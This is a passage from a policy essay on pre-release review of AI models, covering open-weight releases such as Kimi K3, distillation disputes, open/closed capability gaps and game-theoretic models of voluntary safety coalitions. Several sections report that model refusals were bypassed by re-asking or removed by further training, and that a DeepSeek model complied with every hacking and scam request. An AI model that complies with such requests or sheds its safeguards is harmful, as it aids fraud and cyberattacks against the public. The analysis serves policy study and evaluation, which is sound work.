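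Deception law is weakest when a company openly drops a commitment. The FTC might have had a case if Anthropic had kept advertising its unconditional pledge to pause while planning to ignore it. Instead, the company published a new policy without that pledge, so customers could see the change and were not deceived about it.

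## Open-weight models that no one reviews

The FTC can act against a company that breaks a public promise, but it can't act on that ground against a developer that has made none. If that developer also publishes its model's weights, nobody can undo the release, whatever testers find afterwards.

In the first half of 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones, though by some measurements the gap was up to ten months. Reviewing a closed model can therefore give early warning that anyone may soon be able to download a similar one. Companies can use the warning to fix their software, but it helps much less against fraud or biological weapons.

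### What a reviewer loses when the weights are public

If reviewers of a closed model make a mistake, the developer can still retrain the model, ban users or withdraw it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that developers permanently lose such options when they publish the weights.

Classifiers, usage logs and account bans work only while requests pass through computers the developer controls, so they don't apply to someone who runs the model privately. Refusals remain in a private copy because the developer trains them into the model. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, which often removes the refusals easily.

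When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of UK AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models, but that it might resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals) better than other Chinese open-weight models. That resistance matters little once people host the model themselves, since they can circumvent its safeguards, as NIST (2026) acknowledges.

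*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models while people are using them. Fifteen use technology that large providers already run commercially, but they are adequate only if the company hosting the model cooperates and the user is not very skilled. Further training removes any controls built into the model.

The size of the largest models offers some protection. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer. Most people who want to use K3 will therefore go through a hosting company, which can keep records and close accounts. A well-funded criminal group could still rent or buy enough hardware to run K3 itself.

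After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers. Zvi Mowshowitz supports the bill in *AI #179 Part 2* but notes that published weights cannot have a kill switch and that the bill covers only models a company hosts.

A reviewer's conclusion about an open-weight model also has to hold for longer. Users keep getting more out of old models by letting them work for longer, connecting them to better tools or compressing them to run on cheaper machines. The developer of a closed model can respond as this happens, but no one can recall an open-weight model after publication, so the reviewer has to estimate beforehand what users will be able to do with it years later.

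### Kimi K3

Moonshot, a three-year-old Beijing company, launched K3 on 16 July 2026, two days after Hassabis published his plan. At first, customers could use the model only through Moonshot's own service. Demand was so high that the company suspended new subscriptions within two days (Liu, 2026, *What is China’s Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*). Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July and later did so under a custom licence (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

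Moonshot's K3 was the largest open-weight model to date and one of the best models of any kind. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, ranked it just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 in independent tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that K3 cost about half as much per task as Claude Opus 4.8 but gave false answers more readily than Moonshot's previous model.

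Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than frontier US models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The other test, "The Last Ones", is the simulated company network that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over, in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average ExploitBench score for American models.

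| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | — | 0 | 20 on average |
| "The Last Ones", average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| "The Last Ones", complete takeovers in 10 attempts | — | 1 | 6 and 7 for the most capable |

K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, which shows that a model anyone can now download can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself. Ten attempts are too few to establish how often it would succeed, since one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that UK AISI had recorded for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, so K3 was about five months behind on this network.

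These scores understate what K3 adds for a criminal. The American models ran with their safeguards off, but the public gets them with safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before the weights were due. They ran only some of their usual tests because time was short and because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Still, because Moonshot sold access before publishing the weights, outsiders had 11 days to test K3 while Moonshot could still have kept the weights private. Moonshot had no testing agreement with CAISI. If the testers had found that K3 could do everything Mythos Preview could, they could have warned hospitals and banks, but they had no power to delay publication.

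The debate in Washington was mostly about theft and competition. According to Thorbecke's *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions on Chinese AI companies were "on the table". Reports soon followed that officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models themselves. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met several American labs to discuss how US open models could catch up. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* argued that officials had the wrong reason for acting, and that the greater concern was Chinese developers with weak safety practices spreading dangerous capabilities by publishing weights. The testing framework that officials presented in August still left out open-weight models.

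### How much K3 owes to distillation

In distillation, a developer collects another model's answers to a large number of prompts and trains its own model to give similar ones. This can copy some of the other model's skill without access to its weights. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about Chinese companies secretly distilling American models.

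Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable and built an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that he cited information held by the US government. Moonshot denies the accusation. Experts interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that there was no evidence for it.

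There is some evidence that Moonshot deliberately trained K3 on Claude's output, but none of it is conclusive. In February Anthropic said that Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fake accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and it attributed more than 3.4 million of those to Moonshot. The figures are Anthropic's own and predate K3 by five months. After K3's launch, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, analysed its answers statistically and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them. That suggests its training data contained a lot of text written by Claude, but Moonshot could have picked up some of this from the public web.

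Fable itself probably had a limited role in K3's training. Anthropic launched the public version, Fable 5, in June and then disabled it for two weeks, so Moonshot had at most a few weeks to collect Fable 5's answers before launching K3. That might be enough to improve the last stage of training but not to supply most of the knowledge stored in a 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

*On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* similarly argues that distillation clearly explains some of K3's capability, but nowhere near all of it. It notes that K3's unofficial score on a broad capability index fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. That counts against a sudden boost from Fable, although the trend itself may partly reflect years of distillation. Anastasios Angelopoulos, head of the ranking site Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open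 models advance simply by learning from American ones.

Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's ability came from other companies' models. The answer matters for pre-release review as well as trade policy. A developer that depends on distillation cannot start copying a closed model until it has access, so delaying the closed model's release would also delay the copy.

### How far behind open models are

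Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI compared the models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

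The size of the gap depends on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results and treated an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of them. A stricter test, requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score, would have given an average gap of six months. Epoch AI thinks both figures may be too low, because open models do worse on private benchmarks and the closed labs do not always release their best models.

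*How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks to measure the lag between closed and open models. For each score, it measures the time between the first closed model to pass it and the first open model to do so. The gap was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The public figure may be too low, because open developers have probably tuned their models to the public questions, perhaps by accident. But the private figure may be too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform worse.

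UK AISI compared the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, released in June, with that of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On "The Last Ones", a test of long attacks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI considers the result on long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, thinks the wider gap on long attacks fits a pattern in which open models look strong but sometimes generalise less well. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose models compete with open ones.

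The studies disagree about whether open models are catching up. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months it had been for most of 2025. Epoch AI found that the general gap had widened slightly, from three months to four. *How far behind are open models* also found that it had widened since a low point in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. All three results could be true if open developers are catching up in hacking while falling behind elsewhere.

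UK AISI warns against applying its figure to other capabilities or using it to predict whether open models will soon match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. K3's results three months later partly answer that question. The model could occasionally take over the simulated network, but it had not produced any exploits of the most serious kind.

None of these studies measures how far open models trail on biological weapons, the risk reviewers would most like to know about. Any plan that assumes a four-month lag there is based on a guess.

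### A worked example of lead time

Suppose reviewers test a closed model for 30 days and the developer releases it as soon as they finish. Open developers normally match a closed model 120 days after its release, in line with Epoch AI's average. The time between the start of the review and when open developers match the model depends on why they are behind.

If they learn from the released model, for example by distilling it, they cannot begin until day 30. Their version appears on day 150.

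If open-weight models progress independently of closed ones, delaying a closed model does not delay its open equivalent. For example, if a 30-day review moves the closed release from day 0 to day 30, an open equivalent due on day 120 still comes out that day, so the gap between them shrinks from 120 days to 90.

The review might not have delayed the release, because the developer may have started it 30 days before it planned to release the model anyway. In that case, the lead time is 150 days even if open developers work independently.

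| How open developers progress | Did the review delay the closed release? | Open equivalent appears | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| They learn from the closed release | Yes | Day 150 | 150 days |
| Independently | Yes | Day 120 | 120 days |
| Independently | No | Day 150 | 150 days |

Most real cases probably fall in between. Let *g* be the usual gap in days between a closed model and its open equivalent, *n* the length of the review, *r* the number of days it delays the closed release, and *s* the share of that delay that also affects open developers. Without the review, the closed model would have come out on day *n* − *r* and its open equivalent *g* days later. The delay holds the open model back another *sr* days, so the lead time from the start of the review is *n* − *r* + *g* + *sr* days. If the gap is 120 days, a 30-day review delays the release by all 30 days, and *s* = 0.5, the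 lead time is 135 days.

In this example, the gap matters far more than the length of the review. Doubling the review to 60 days would add at most 30 days, and none if open developers work independently and the extra month delays the closed release. Widening the gap from four months to seven would add about 90 days. Long reviews also have a drawback when open developers work independently, because if a review delayed the closed model by 120 days, the open model would reach the public at the same time.

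The review changes who has the capability first, even when it adds nothing to the lead time. Without a review, attackers and defenders can both use the closed model from day 0. During a 30-day review, only the developer, the reviewers and any chosen defenders can use it. The developer can extend that advantage by first limiting the model to trusted partners, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. If the partner stage lasted 60 days and no partner leaked access, an open-weight developer that depended on distillation would be delayed until day 210, though one that worked independently would still arrive on day 120.

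All of this assumes that reviewers recognise the danger on day 0. If they find it on day 90, defenders with a 120-day lead have 30 days left.

### What defenders can do in four months

Software companies can use the four months to run the closed model on their own code, fix the flaws it finds and send out updates before an open model finds the same ones. The clearinghouse that the June order created is meant to spread such fixes. A browser that updates itself could be safe within days of a patch. Hospital scanners and factory controllers are harder to patch because some run for years on old software and their owners cannot easily take them offline, so four months may be enough for only the most urgent repairs.

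Patching also has to continue, because attackers can use an open model to look for flaws in next year's code. Defenders keep their advantage only if they continue to check new software with a better model than the attackers have, so a steady four-month lead helps them more than a single four-month head start.

But some dangers can't be fixed by patching software. Just Security's *Test standardize restrict Chinese AI* notes that a DeepSeek model complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, including romance frauds that draw victims into fake investments. Banks can watch for suspicious payments and the police can warn the public, but romance frauds exploit lonely people's trust.

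Biological weapons show the limits of advance warning most clearly. Governments can use a warning to tighten checks on DNA orders or begin stockpiling medicines, and both would help. But they could not develop, test and distribute a vaccine against an unknown pathogen in 120 days. If a model gives serious help to someone trying to start an epidemic, its weights need to stay private, and a few months' notice of their release is a poor substitute.

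### The case for publishing weights

UK AISI measures the progress of open-weight models because it is worried about them, but it also thinks they have benefits. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending private data to anyone, adapt it to its work, and rely on it without the provider changing or withdrawing it. Some safety research, including some of UK AISI's, requires access to the weights.

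Open models also limit what closed companies can charge. One of UK AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers also pay these lower prices. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest open models as capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. The investor David Sacks accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to remove competition from open models.

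Some supporters of open-weight models argue that openness is safer. TechCentral reports that Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, believes security comes from broad access. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned that a world relying on a single model would have a single point of failure. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July breach gave these supporters a good example.

Later in July, while a ban on Chinese models was under discussion, supporters of open weights published an open letter, which Mowshowitz reads as a response to the possible ban. He thinks open-weight frontier models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. He also argues that a law cannot prevent catastrophic misuse if it guarantees everyone the right to publish any open model, whatever the government finds.

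Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, reached a similar conclusion with more regret. He wrote that, without a major technical breakthrough in safety, the national security implications of publishing frontier weights were becoming too severe. Both he and Huang have a stake in the issue, since OpenAI competes with free models and Huang's company sells the chips that run them.

Some of these benefits do not require publishing the weights of frontier models. A developer could lend its weights to vetted safety researchers under a contract. It could also give trained defenders a closed model with fewer safeguards, although Hugging Face needed help too urgently to wait weeks for approval. The competition that open models provide is harder to replace. If only a few companies are allowed to offer the most capable models, they can raise prices because customers will have no alternative.

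Huang is right that relying on one model would be dangerous, but a popular open model can also become a shared point of failure. If researchers find a way to hijack it, no company can fix all the copies.

Much of this disagreement disappears for models that could not do serious harm even if misused, and the case for publishing those is strong. It is hard to decide which models qualify, but a developer can investigate this before publication.

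### Testing open weights before publication

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of its first open-weight language models in years to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, noted that the company could not take the weights back once they were public. OpenAI released the models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b using a method it called malicious fine-tuning. The researchers assumed that attackers would remove the model's safeguards, so they tried to build the attackers' version themselves. They trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and at hacking, through capture-the-flag challenges, and then tested the result.

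The altered model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold in both subjects. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI counted these results in favour of release. Outside experts reviewed the method beforehand, but OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself, so this was only partly a pre-release review.

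A standards body could run the same kind of test if a developer lent it the weights before publication. The reviewers would need more than the usual access, because they would have to retrain the model, not just send it questions. The cost could be a problem, since K3 has more than 20 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b and CAISI's budget is small. The result would also be a lower limit on the danger, because the reviewers would have perhaps a month to find the best way to retrain the model, and attackers have years.

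OpenAI's comparison with models that were already public is reasonable for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if criminals can download an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But the standard gets weaker every time someone publishes a more capable model without review. After K3, a developer could use the same comparison to defend releasing a model that can sometimes take over a small company's network. The next developer could compare its model with that one, and the danger could grow greatly over a series of releases even if each added only a little.

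## When partial membership lowers total risk

If each developer adds risk to a common total, every careful member makes the public somewhat safer, even when other developers go unreviewed. But if the least careful developer sets the level of risk for everyone, one unreviewed developer may undo all the members' work.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer classified public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped to provide them, by how individual efforts combine. The usual theory assumes that only the total effort matters, as with carbon emissions, where a tonne saved anywhere counts the same. A weakest-link good depends on the smallest effort. If several landowners each build a stretch of dyke, the flood comes in at the lowest stretch, so raising the others doesn't help. A best-shot good depends on the largest effort. Caparrós and Finus,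 in *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, give the example of a cure for Ebola, which only one laboratory has to find.

AI safety has elements of all three. Accidents mostly add up, because each developer's agents delete files and leak data independently, so fewer accidents at one company means fewer in total. Misuse is closer to a weakest link, since criminals can choose which model to use. But a badly guarded model helps them only if it is capable enough for the crime, so the weakest link is the least guarded of the models that are capable enough.

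Loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it, is harder to classify. It resembles the dyke in that one such system might harm everyone. But if several developers each have some chance of building one, a developer that lowers its own chance still lowers the total risk.

Repairing a flaw in widely used software is a best-shot good. Once one reviewer finds the flaw and the software's maker issues a patch, everyone who installs the patch is safer, including from attackers who use a non-member's model.

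People are less inclined to free ride when the smallest contribution determines the result for everyone, because anyone who shirks also lowers their own result. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, using experiments in which players moved in turn. As they had predicted, free riding was lowest for these weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods, where the largest contribution determines the result.

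That is encouraging for a voluntary body, but AI developers also compete with each other, which Polborn (2025) models in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. Each developer *i* chooses *x*ᵢ, how loosely it restricts its AI. A catastrophe occurs if the highest *x*ᵢ exceeds a threshold that nobody knows in advance. Otherwise, developer *i* wins the market with probability *x*ᵢ^α / Σ*x*ⱼ^α, where α measures how strongly having a more powerful product affects who wins.

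In this model, the least strict developer sets the risk for everyone. A stricter developer can relax to that level without adding risk, and doing so makes it more likely to win. In equilibrium, all developers are therefore equally lax, and how lax they are depends only on the one that most wants to win. If members stay strict while a non-member does not, the members lose market share without reducing the risk.

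### An example with five developers

The following numbers are illustrative. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that developer *i* causes a disaster over some period. If the developers' risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

R = 1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ),

where Π means multiplying the terms for all the developers together. Suppose four developers have a risk of 2% each and will join a standards body, while a fifth has a risk of 10% and will not. The total is 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.90, or 17.0%.

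| Case | Each member's risk | Non-member's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 2% | 10% | 17.0% |
| Review halves the members' risk | 1% | 10% | 13.5% |
| Review removes the members' risk entirely | 0% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Only the non-member halves its risk | 2% | 5% | 12.4% |
| All five halve their risk | 1% | 5% | 8.7% |
| Review halves the members' risk, but the non-member's rises | 1% | 13.6% | 17.0% |

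Reviewing the four members lowers total risk by about 3.4 percentage points. Halving the risk from the one non-member would lower it by 4.6 points, more than halving the risk from all four members would. A review body in this position should therefore spend some of its money on the developer that won't join, for example by giving it free tests and safety tools.

The last row shows how the gain can disappear. If members' products arrive later or become more restricted, some users and staff may move to the non-member. If that raises the non-member's risk above about 13.6%, the public is worse off than with no review.

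That shift might not have to be large. Suppose all five developers start with the same number of users and each one's risk is proportional to that number. If a tenth of every member's users moved to the non-member, the non-member's risk would rise to 14%, each member's would fall to 0.9%, and the total would be 17.1%. A small move raises the total so much because each user of the non-member's model adds ten times as much risk as a user of a reviewed one. If the non-member were nearly as careful as the members, even a large move would hardly change the total.

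The selection effect makes the gain easier to lose. If the members already tested their models well, review might cut each member's risk by only a tenth, to 1.8%. The total risk would then be 16.3%, and the improvement would disappear if the non-member's risk rose to 10.7%.

All of these figures rest on the assumption that the developers' risks are independent, which is doubtful for AI. Developers use similar training methods, so the same hidden fault could appear in several models at once. In the extreme case, all the developers face one unknown threshold, as in Polborn's model, and the total risk equals the highest individual risk. That is 10% both before and after the review, so the members' efforts don't lower the total.

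Developers' risks are also linked through the people who use their models. A criminal whom a member turns away can try the non-member, so some of the risk that review removes from the members moves to the non-member. But the reviewers' discoveries could also help the non-member reduce its own risk. If that risk fell from 10% to 8%, the total would fall to 11.6%.

### Why a member might leave

Even when review lowers the total risk, each developer might prefer to leave the work to the others. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) studies this problem for treaties that no third party can enforce, and concludes that such treaties can achieve little. A simple version of his argument applies to developers if we substitute safety effort for pollution cuts.

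Each of *N* identical developers chooses an effort *q*, and the efforts add up to *Q*. Each developer receives a benefit of *bQ* and bears a cost of *cq*²/2 for its own effort. A non-member stops when one more unit of effort would cost it as much as it gains, so *cq* = *b* and *q* = *b*/*c*. The *k* members choose the effort that is best for them as a group. One more unit benefits all *k* of them, so each provides *q* = *kb*/*c*.

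Total effort is therefore (*b*/*c*)(*k*² + *N* − *k*), and after paying for its own effort a member is left with

(*b*²/*c*)(*N* − *k* + *k*²/2).

If it leaves, it cuts its effort to *b*/*c*, and the *k* − 1 remaining members cut theirs to (*k* − 1)*b*/*c*. It then gets

(*b*²/*c*)((*k* − 1)² + *N* − *k* + 1/2).

Subtracting the first payoff from the second gives the gain from leaving:

(*b*²/2*c*)(*k* − 1)(*k* − 3).

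A member gains by leaving whenever *k* is greater than three, so a larger coalition loses members until only three remain. At three, a member is indifferent between staying and leaving.

With five developers and *b* = *c* = 1, total effort is 5 if they all act alone. A coalition of three more than doubles it to 11, and full cooperation would raise it to 25. The two developers that stay out of the coalition gain most, with a payoff of 10.5 each, compared with 6.5 for each member.

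SAFA's three founders are half of the companies that signed the White House accord. A three-member agreement therefore looks more promising among frontier AI companies than in a climate treaty among nearly 200 countries, where three members would be far too few.

Several of the model's assumptions fit AI companies badly. The companies differ greatly from one another. They also compete, so a developer that leaves may win customers from those that stay, which makes leaving more tempting than the formula implies. In the model, members stay partly because the others would take less care if they left, but SAFA seems very unlikely to test Google's models less thoroughly because OpenAI had resigned.

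The model also leaves out benefits that only members enjoy. Caparrós and Finus explain that when companies share research only among themselves and gain an advantage over outsiders, outsiders want to join, and in most models everyone joins. A standards body could reserve its test tools or its warnings about new attacks for members. But the more useful a tool or warning is for safety, the more dangerous it is to withhold it from the least careful developer.

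For weakest-link goods, Caparrós and Finus find that identical players need no agreement. When players differ, no stable coalition does better than everyone acting alone, unless those who gain most pay the others. Well-designed payments make a useful coalition possible, but the differences between players that make it most stable also leave it the least to achieve. This supports paying for a reluctant developer's safety work, but only if that developer would accept the money and use it well.

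Another way to hold a larger group together is to ask less of each member. Finus and Maus argue in *Modesty may pay!* that modest targets can bring in more countries and make an agreement more successful overall. Suppose members in the model above provide only half the effort that would be best for them as a group. A member then gains by leaving only if the coalition has at least seven members, so a coalition of six can hold. With ten developers, total effort is 22, compared with 16 for a fully ambitious coalition of three.

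So a standards body might do more good with undemanding tests and many members. This assumes that each developer's efforts add to the total reduction in risk. If the risk depends mainly on the least careful developer, three careful members do little to lower it, and the body should set requirements that the least careful developer might accept.

### When delay makes a race more dangerous

Reviewing some developers can also change how careful the others are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has capability *c* and chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

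A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's level of precaution is *s*, the runner-up must cut its own to just below *s* − Δ to overtake, and its chance of success is then equal to that lower level. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is better for the runner-up when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can deter it only by keeping *s* at or below Δ/*e*, or at most 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than that.

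With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's precautions are 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. In this example, a review then slows one team by 0.1.

| Team delayed | Lead | Leader's precautions | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.50 | 50% |
| The leader | 0.2 | 0.33 | 67% |
| The runner-up | 0.4 | 0.67 | 33% |

Delay eases the pressure when it slows the developers who are behind, but adds to it when it slows the leader. This is a problem for the 2026 proposals because their likely members are the leading developers. If a 30-day delay cut a four-month lead by a quarter, then in the model the leader's precautions would also fall by a quarter, unless the lead was large enough for complete safety anyway.

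A minimum standard has a similar flaw if only the leader accepts it. Suppose the leader in the example must take precautions of at least 0.8. The runner-up can now win with precautions just below 0.5, so the risk of disaster is still about 50%, but the winner is the team that refused to join. If both teams accepted the standard, the leader could take complete precautions and still win.

The model exaggerates how much companies respond to one another. It has a single prize and each team chooses only once, whereas an open-weight developer can do good business without ever overtaking the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models races between states. In those races, a laggard that is far behind or only moderately hostile does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up, but a capable and very hostile one will cut corners for a chance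 to win. By that reasoning, a month's delay should matter little if the nearest non-member is a commercial rival that is far behind, and a great deal if it is a close rival backed by a hostile government.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that more teams usually make the race more dangerous, since the leader is likely to have somebody close behind. In Polborn's model, however, the danger can be greatest with two competitors, because a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins when there are more. So it is unclear whether a body would make the race safer by encouraging its members to merge their projects. Reducing enmity between teams is a better aim, because Armstrong and colleagues find that it never adds to the risk.

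### When companies can watch and respond

Developers can change their plans when a rival speeds up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

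If that risk is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and self-interest can lead them to hold their pace to that of safety research without a regulator. Between these extremes, racing and restraint are both stable, because each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. One company cannot bring about restraint just by slowing down. In one example, a company that briefly slows while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once.

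The difference is only about 1.5%. In this middle range, a standards body might do a lot of good with very little power, because it only has to convince each company that the other will slow down too. But the model has just two companies. A third company outside the agreement could keep racing, and the members might then have no reason to slow down.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. When companies see each other's progress only at deployment, one that abandons restraint can race unnoticed until then. If safety research moves at half the companies' top speed and models stay internal for six months, that company could build a lead worth three months of top-speed work before its rival found out. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for embedded evaluators who reveal internal progress early.

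Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. The two results differ largely because Armstrong's teams choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can punish cheating by racing. An evaluator could address both concerns by reporting whether each member had kept to the agreed pace, without publishing how far each had progressed.

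### Reasons to join and reasons to stay out

Prestige may explain why ten AI companies signed the Paris call, though signing brought them no obvious commercial benefit. But prestige can attract the wrong members, as Responsible Care attracted the heavier polluters.

Customers have given developers little reason to join a voluntary review scheme. Demand for Kimi K3 was high even though Moonshot had no testing agreement with the American government. Banks and hospitals may demand more than individual subscribers do, but buyers mostly care about harm to themselves, and membership is also meant to protect other people.

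Insurers could reward membership, as the nuclear industry's insurer does. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thinks insurers could be especially effective against catastrophes that hurt people other than the customer, where ordinary market pressure is weak. But he doubts this will happen without government intervention. He proposes a law requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so his doubts about the market are more persuasive than his enthusiasm for insurance.

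Fear of the law is probably the main reason American companies have joined, as the pressure from officials behind SAFA suggests. A foreign developer with no American business to lose has much less to fear.

Delay is the main reason to stay out, but it may do less harm than developers fear. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days after SecureBio first got access, and could prepare for the launch in the meantime. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) rejects the idea that safety oversight slows developers prohibitively, and points out that since July 2023 China has required security assessments and content reviews before generative AI is deployed. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier under those rules. Their absence from an American body therefore does not mean that nobody checks their models, although a content review would not show how well a model can hack.

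Joining can also expose a developer to penalties it would otherwise avoid. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race in which developers that promise to be safe and then break that promise are slowed down as punishment, while those that never promised are not punished. A developer that doubts it can keep the rules therefore has a good reason not to join. In the same model, a promise counts only if all the parties agree to it. A standards body could similarly delay its most burdensome rules until named rivals had joined, so that the leader would not have to slow down alone.

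### When it helps, does nothing or harms

When the individual risks are small and independent, the total risk is close to their sum. Partial membership then lowers the total if the members' combined reductions are larger than any increase among non-members. This is most likely for accidents, because the members have a large share of the users, a safer model at one company prevents accidents whatever the others do, and non-members have no obvious reason to become more careless.

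Partial membership reduces the risk of misuse mainly until someone could do the same damage with an unreviewed model. After that, the safeguards on members' models do little to stop a criminal who can switch, although any defences people built before then still help.

Membership also doesn't reduce risk when members would have run the same tests anyway. It could even increase risk if others take membership as a reason to be less careful. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) shows how this might happen in a model with one general-purpose developer and several specialists who adapt its technology. A weak safety standard for the specialists alone can leave the final products less safe than no standard would, because the general-purpose developer cuts its spending on safety. Similarly, an open-weight developer could do less testing because the companies that host its model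 have joined a standards body.

A review that slows the leading developers is most likely to do harm when the risk is loss of control, because it might push them and a close, hostile rival into taking fewer precautions. The reviewing body can reduce this danger by running its tests while the developer prepares for launch, so that a model that passes is not delayed. It cannot eliminate the danger, because a model that fails has to wait while a non-member remains free to release its own.

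## What arms-control treaties with missing signatories show

Arms-control treaties have often worked better than one would expect from their membership. Nuclear testing has almost stopped under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never taken effect. But treaties have rarely stopped a government that badly wanted a weapon. The Soviet Union helped write the ban on biological weapons and then committed the largest known breach of it.

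On the whole, this record is more favorable to voluntary AI review than critics expect. The large exception is the publication of model weights, because it lets anyone use the model, while a country that refuses to sign a weapons treaty mostly arms only itself.

### The case against restraining only the careful

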